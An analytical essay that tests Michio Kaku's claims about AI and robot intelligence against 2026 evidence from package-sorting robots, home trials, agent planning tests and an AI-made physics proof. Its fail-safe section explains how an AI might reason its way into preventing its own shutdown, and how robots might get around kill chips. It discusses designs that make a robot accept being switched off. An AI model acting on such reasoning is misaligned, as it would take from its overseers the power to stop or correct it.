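Kaku could reply that he was talking about a takeover, not about accidents. He did also worry about a drone with a short circuit, which has no self-awareness either. The distinction is reasonable, and his formal definition fits it better than his slogans do. A system that set out to resist human control would need to predict what people might do to it and plan around that, so its model of the future would have to include itself. That is self-awareness in Kaku's sense, and it requires no feelings or hatred. But it's a fairly modest ability for a program that can already plan, and nothing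 in the definition ties it to monkeys or to the year 2100.

### The chip

Kaku never explained how the chip would recognise a murderous thought. In a neural network, a plan exists only as a pattern in a very large set of numbers, and the chip would have to tell a dangerous pattern from a harmless one. A humanoid robot could carry the chip in its head, but Kaku also uses "robot" to cover AI agents, and it's unclear where the chip would go in software that can run on many computers in a data centre.

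He expected the chip to fail eventually. When Der Spiegel asked whether robots wouldn't be clever enough to remove it themselves, he said, "Sure, but that won't happen until after 2100." He told New Atlas that robots "won't be stupid" and would get around every fail-safe at some point in the 22nd century. But he also expected robots to reach a monkey's intelligence, and so need the chip, at the end of the 21st century, which means the chip might be useful for only a few years.

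It might not last that long, because a machine can have a reason to avoid being switched off well before it's smarter than people. Suppose a system is certain to achieve its goal if it keeps running, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is then 90 percent. If it can prevent the switch-off without any downside, that chance rises to 100 percent, so preventing it is the better choice. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, including a harmless one like fetching coffee, unless the designers have given the system some reason to accept being stopped.

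The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. He's right that nobody should assume a machine has an animal's drives. But a machine told to fetch coffee would stay on without any survival instinct, because it can calculate that it can't fetch the coffee when it's off.

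A more promising answer is to change what the machine is trying to do. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley analysed a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. If the owner reaches for the switch, the robot can take that as evidence that its plan was bad, which gives it a reason to let the owner switch it off. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain of its judgement, or if the owner often makes mistakes. So the designers would have to build in the uncertainty from the start, which is harder than adding a chip later.

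Kaku's other model for a fail-safe was the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Kaku told Curiosity Daily that a robot whose laws contradict each other will shut down. But in "Runaround", the 1942 story that introduced the laws, a robot runs in circles when two of the laws conflict, while the two men who depend on it are in danger of dying.

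Kaku wants humans to merge with the robots once the fail-safes stop working. New Atlas asked him why robots that had surpassed us would want that. He answered that aliens have probably left us alone because we have nothing to offer them, just as people get bored of talking to deer in a forest. His comparison seems to imply that the robots would refuse.

Even if Kaku's dates are right, people may not be able to wait to start work on a fail-safe. In *The Future of Humanity* he mentions a computer scientist who was no more bothered by machine intelligence than by overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered this joke by comparing AI research to a project to move the whole human race to Mars with no plan for what anyone will breathe. How early to start depends on how long a working fail-safe takes to develop, which Kaku did not estimate. He also knew the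 dates were uncertain. Some of the researchers he cited in 2010 expected the singularity within 20 years, or by about 2030.

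## The May 2026 interview, and the machines it described

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, Fareed Zakaria of CNN asked Kaku about AI. Kaku called chatbots "glorified tape recorders". He said a chatbot takes snippets of human writing from the web, "splices them together and passes it off as if it created these things" (CNN, 2023). He added that chatbots can't tell true from false, and that the public was too worried about a technology that would make people more productive. He used the tape recorder comparison much as he had used the cockroach one, to calm people down.

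The replies were mixed. PC Gamer's *AI chatbots and large language models* agreed with him. Hetzner (2023), in *Top physicist says chatbots are just ‘glorified tape recorders’*, compared his view to that of Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who had called the technology "a sort of warped mirror" of the internet. Readers of the technology site Slashdot disagreed with one another under *Top Physicist Says Chatbots Are Just 'Glorified Tape Recorders'*, and some joked that Kaku was a glorified chatbot himself. One reader asked how a program that only rearranges snippets would know which grammatical changes to make to fit them together. Another thought Kaku was right, but called the chatbot "an averaging tape recorder".

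The question about grammar is a good one, because a language model composes its answer a word or part of a word at a time rather than cutting pieces from stored web pages. It does this using weights learned in training, which take up far less space than the training text. A model can still recite passages that appeared often in that text, so the tape recorder comparison has some basis. Kaku was more accurate about truth, since the chatbots of 2023 often made up facts. But his claim that the difference between true and false "has to be put in by a human" has become less accurate, because developers now train models partly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

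### Bartlett's questions

On 21 May 2026 the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett released an interview with Kaku on his podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. A notice on Kaku's website, *KAKU ON DOAC* (2026), lists the theory of everything, life beyond Earth and quantum computing among its subjects, but not AI. When they did get to AI, Kaku said that many robots have "the intelligence of a bug, an insect". (The transcript is machine-made, so the odd word may be wrong.)

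Bartlett challenged this. When he asked about language models, Kaku applied the remark to them too. Bartlett brought up models that perform at PhD level and asked whether they can be original. He then mentioned a humanoid robot that had been sorting packages for days on a live stream, AI agents that make plans, and the delivery robots on the streets of Los Angeles. Kaku thought no robot could help someone come up with a new theory of physics or go to the supermarket for eggs.

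Few people have published a reply to the cockroach remark itself. Dixon was answering Kaku's comments about the *Terminator* films, and the Slashdot readers were arguing about the tape recorder. Bartlett's questions seem to be the most thorough challenge to the remark in the 27 years since the newspaper column.

### A new theory of physics

Claims that models are at "PhD level" usually rest on exam results. One well-known exam, GPQA, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote in 2023 so that the answers would be hard to look up. People who have or are pursuing a PhD in the subject get about 65 percent right. By the end of 2025, the best models scored above 90 percent on GPQA's most carefully vetted questions. But the question writers already knew the answers, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of originality.

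Kaku set a much harder test when he said, "You can't come up with a new theory of physics talking to a robot." Five months later, on 26 October 2026, OpenAI came fairly close to a counterexample when it released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published the original equations in 1954, and since the 1970s physicists have used a version of them to describe the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The "pure" theory includes gluons, the particles that carry the force, but leaves out the quarks they act on.

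Physicists use the theory every day, but proving that it exists is difficult because quantum fields fluctuate at every scale, and a straightforward calculation that adds up all these fluctuations gives infinity. Physicists can avoid this by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points a distance *a* apart, then repeating the calculation on finer and finer grids. Roughly speaking, the theory exists if the results approach definite values as *a* shrinks to zero, and if those values meet some basic requirements, such as agreeing with special relativity and never producing a negative probability. Physicists had good numerical evidence for this, but nobody had proved it in four dimensions.

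A computer has checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) also complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half is the "mass gap", which requires a number Δ greater than zero such that every state of the theory other than empty space has an energy of at least Δ. A light wave, by contrast, can carry as little energy as you like. The gap would help explain why the strong force, unlike electromagnetism, has such a short range. The mass gap problem was still open in late November, when Dan Kagan-Kans published *I spoke to seven physics experts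 grappling with the AI revolution*.

None of this is a new theory of physics, which would propose laws that experiments could in principle distinguish from the old ones. OpenAI's proof shows that a theory people wrote down 72 years ago makes mathematical sense, and it doesn't change any predictions. Kaku's claim therefore still holds, but his tape recorder comparison fits less well, because there was no existing proof to play back. The committee pointed out that the proof built on earlier human work, as most proofs by people also do.

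The bigger problem is that Kaku's test can't support his ranking. Most physics PhDs never come up with a new theory either, yet they are more intelligent than insects. To show that a machine is no more intelligent than an insect, he would need a test that a mouse could pass and the machine couldn't.

### Two hundred hours of parcels

The live stream came from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. It started on 14 May 2026, a week before the episode came out, and Figure had planned for it to last only eight hours. Three of the company's F.03 robots took turns at a conveyor belt, one working while the others charged. The working robot picked up each package, found the barcode and put the package back with the barcode facing the right way. According to Noqta (2026), Figure counted roughly 249,560 packages after 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds.

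During the stream, Figure also held a ten-hour contest between the robots and an intern called Aime. According to ForkLog (2026), Aime won by 12,924 packages to 12,732, a margin of about 1.5 percent, and finished with a sore left forearm. "This is the last time a human will ever win," wrote Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive. The robots had become much faster. In February, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robots for the research group Epoch AI, had estimated that a Figure robot in an earlier one-hour package-handling demonstration was about four times slower than an average worker.

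Some viewers suspected that people were controlling the robots remotely, because the robots sometimes paused or touched their heads. Adcock flatly denied it, according to The Rundown Robotics. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that the roboticist Ayanna Howard noticed packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot had knocked off the belt. She also said the robots were doing only one small part of package sorting. A real logistics centre needs a much wider range of skills, including dealing with whatever goes wrong.

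Howard's second point weakens the stream as evidence against Kaku. Repeating one task a quarter of a million times takes stamina and reliability, but insects are good at repetition too. Still, the robots had to find the barcode on each package, which would have been far beyond the machines Kaku described in 2010.

Robots of this kind have also done useful work off camera. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where an earlier Figure model placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. The work took around 1,250 hours, or about 50 seconds a part, and BMW put up extra safety barriers for it.

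### Agents that plan

Bartlett's point about AI agents was more damaging, because planning is the top level of Kaku's theory of consciousness, and Kaku had said robots could simulate the future in only one direction. Agents plan in many directions. An agent asked to fix a fault in a program typically lists possible causes, picks one to test first, and changes the plan if the test rules it out. Programmers who use agents can watch this happen, but it's harder to judge how good the plans are, because an agent might succeed just by trying everything quickly.

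Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) measured this in *TasteVal*, a test of the ability to choose experiments worth doing, which researchers call taste. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model or the human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. The score depended on how much computing the experiments used, so trying everything would have been a poor strategy.

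The researchers recruited 24 experts and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, which means roughly that it needed less than half the computing to get equally far. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Projecting that trend back five months puts the best model of May 2026 at about 0.7 times the efficiency of the best human attempts. The experts were therefore probably still ahead when Kaku gave the interview, but by a much smaller margin than one would expect over a machine with the intelligence of a cockroach.

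*TasteVal* is a limited test of planning because all eight tasks are in AI research, where experiments run on computers and give clear results fairly quickly. Planning a wedding or a war requires predicting what other people will do, which is level two of Kaku's theory. The test also provides little evidence of self-awareness in Kaku's sense, since a model can choose experiments well without representing itself. But choosing well requires comparing several possible futures, which Kaku says no animal other than humans can do.

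### Buying eggs

"Go to the supermarket and buy me some eggs, no robot can do that," Kaku said. This is a much better test than the one about physics, because it's an errand most ten-year-olds could manage and it combines several skills that robots mostly have separately.

Rivière and Denain found that navigation was the most mature ability of robots, and that wheeled robots, four-legged robots and drones already delivered food to paying customers in a few cities. The wheeled ones travel at around 7 kilometres an hour and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Mars rovers have also advanced since Sojourner. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, navigates the terrain on its own and picks some of its own scientific targets.

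But a delivery robot like those Bartlett had seen in Los Angeles does only this part of the errand. Someone at the shop puts the food in, and the customer takes it out. Kaku's robot would also have to open doors, find the right shelf, pick up a box of eggs without crushing it and pay. Machines have done some of this. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm, handles goods as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It stays in one place, though, in an area closed to people, and signals for help when it can't manage an item. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence took about five times as long as a person would to unlock a door with a key, and had apparently trained on that lock.

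None of the robots in Rivière and Denain's survey could do the whole errand, so Kaku is probably right about the eggs. (If all you want is the eggs, an AI agent can order them online, and in some places a robot will bring them to your door.)

### Work in unfamiliar homes

Homes are a good place to look for the same weakness, because no two are alike. In September 2026, Figure tested Helix 2.5, a new AI model for its robots, in 30 homes that the robots had never entered. Adcock (2026) called working in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics". The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels.

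According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, a robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys on the floor to pass the tidying task, and it got no credit for finishing part of any job. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure. The robots had practised the three jobs elsewhere, but not in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding.

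They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, as another Chinese site, 凤凰网, reported in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The most informative comparison is with a second model that had the same design and the same practice at the three jobs, but had not first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of data on how people move and handle things. It succeeded only 9 percent of the time. Language models improved in a similar way, by learning from a huge and varied body of human material before anyone taught them a particular task.

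Figure ran this test itself and chose the jobs, and a robot that fails to make the bed nearly half the time is too unreliable to be a good housekeeper. Salvador notes that the company says general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. But companies are already trying to sell the robot butlers and maids that Kaku didn't expect before 2050. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports on a San Francisco firm betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service. In June, Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, described a robot on wheels that fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. It did this in a model apartment in Wuhan, which may have been tidier than a lived-in home.

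Demonstrations like these are hard to judge when a person may be at the controls. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot that will do basic jobs alone. For unfamiliar jobs, its owner can book a remote expert to supervise it. 1X has shown NEO watering plants, but Rivière and Denain thought it didn't appear to be doing so autonomously. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required a remote operator.

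The use of remote control gives Kaku's remark some support. If a robot can do a job when a person steers it but not when it steers itself, then its arms and motors are good enough and it lacks the ability to perceive and decide. That is a lack of intelligence, at least of the kind an animal uses to get around.

### If he meant only bodies

The best defence of Kaku is that his remark is about robots in the strict sense, machines that must sense and act in the physical world. On this reading, he was describing a real phenomenon, Moravec's paradox. In 2026 AI could prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the best humanoids still failed at nearly half of their chores in an unfamiliar house. Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) treats doing laundry as a harder test of a humanoid than athletics, and the evidence supports this.

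Robots do well when nothing changes. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4 percent. Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 95 percent on T-shirts and shorts but 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain identified the move to new objects and places as the main bottleneck, and they put cooking simple meals at the earliest of their five stages of development. A cockroach can get around an unfamiliar kitchen without anyone first collecting data there.

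Even this version of the remark fits robots that handle objects much better than those that drive or fly, since robots already drive passengers and inspect pipelines on the seabed. The jump from 9 to 56 percent also suggests that training on human behaviour is starting to solve the problem of operating in unfamiliar places, so the lag may not last for the decades that Kaku's ladder requires.

But Kaku also applied the remark to language models when Bartlett asked about them, and his challenge about a new theory of physics doesn't depend on physical ability. Twelve years earlier, he had used the word "robot" just as loosely for Watson. The narrower reading also wouldn't support the conclusion he wants to draw. Knowing that humanoids are bad at making beds won't do much to reassure someone who worries about AI agents, because an agent that writes software or runs experiments doesn't need hands.
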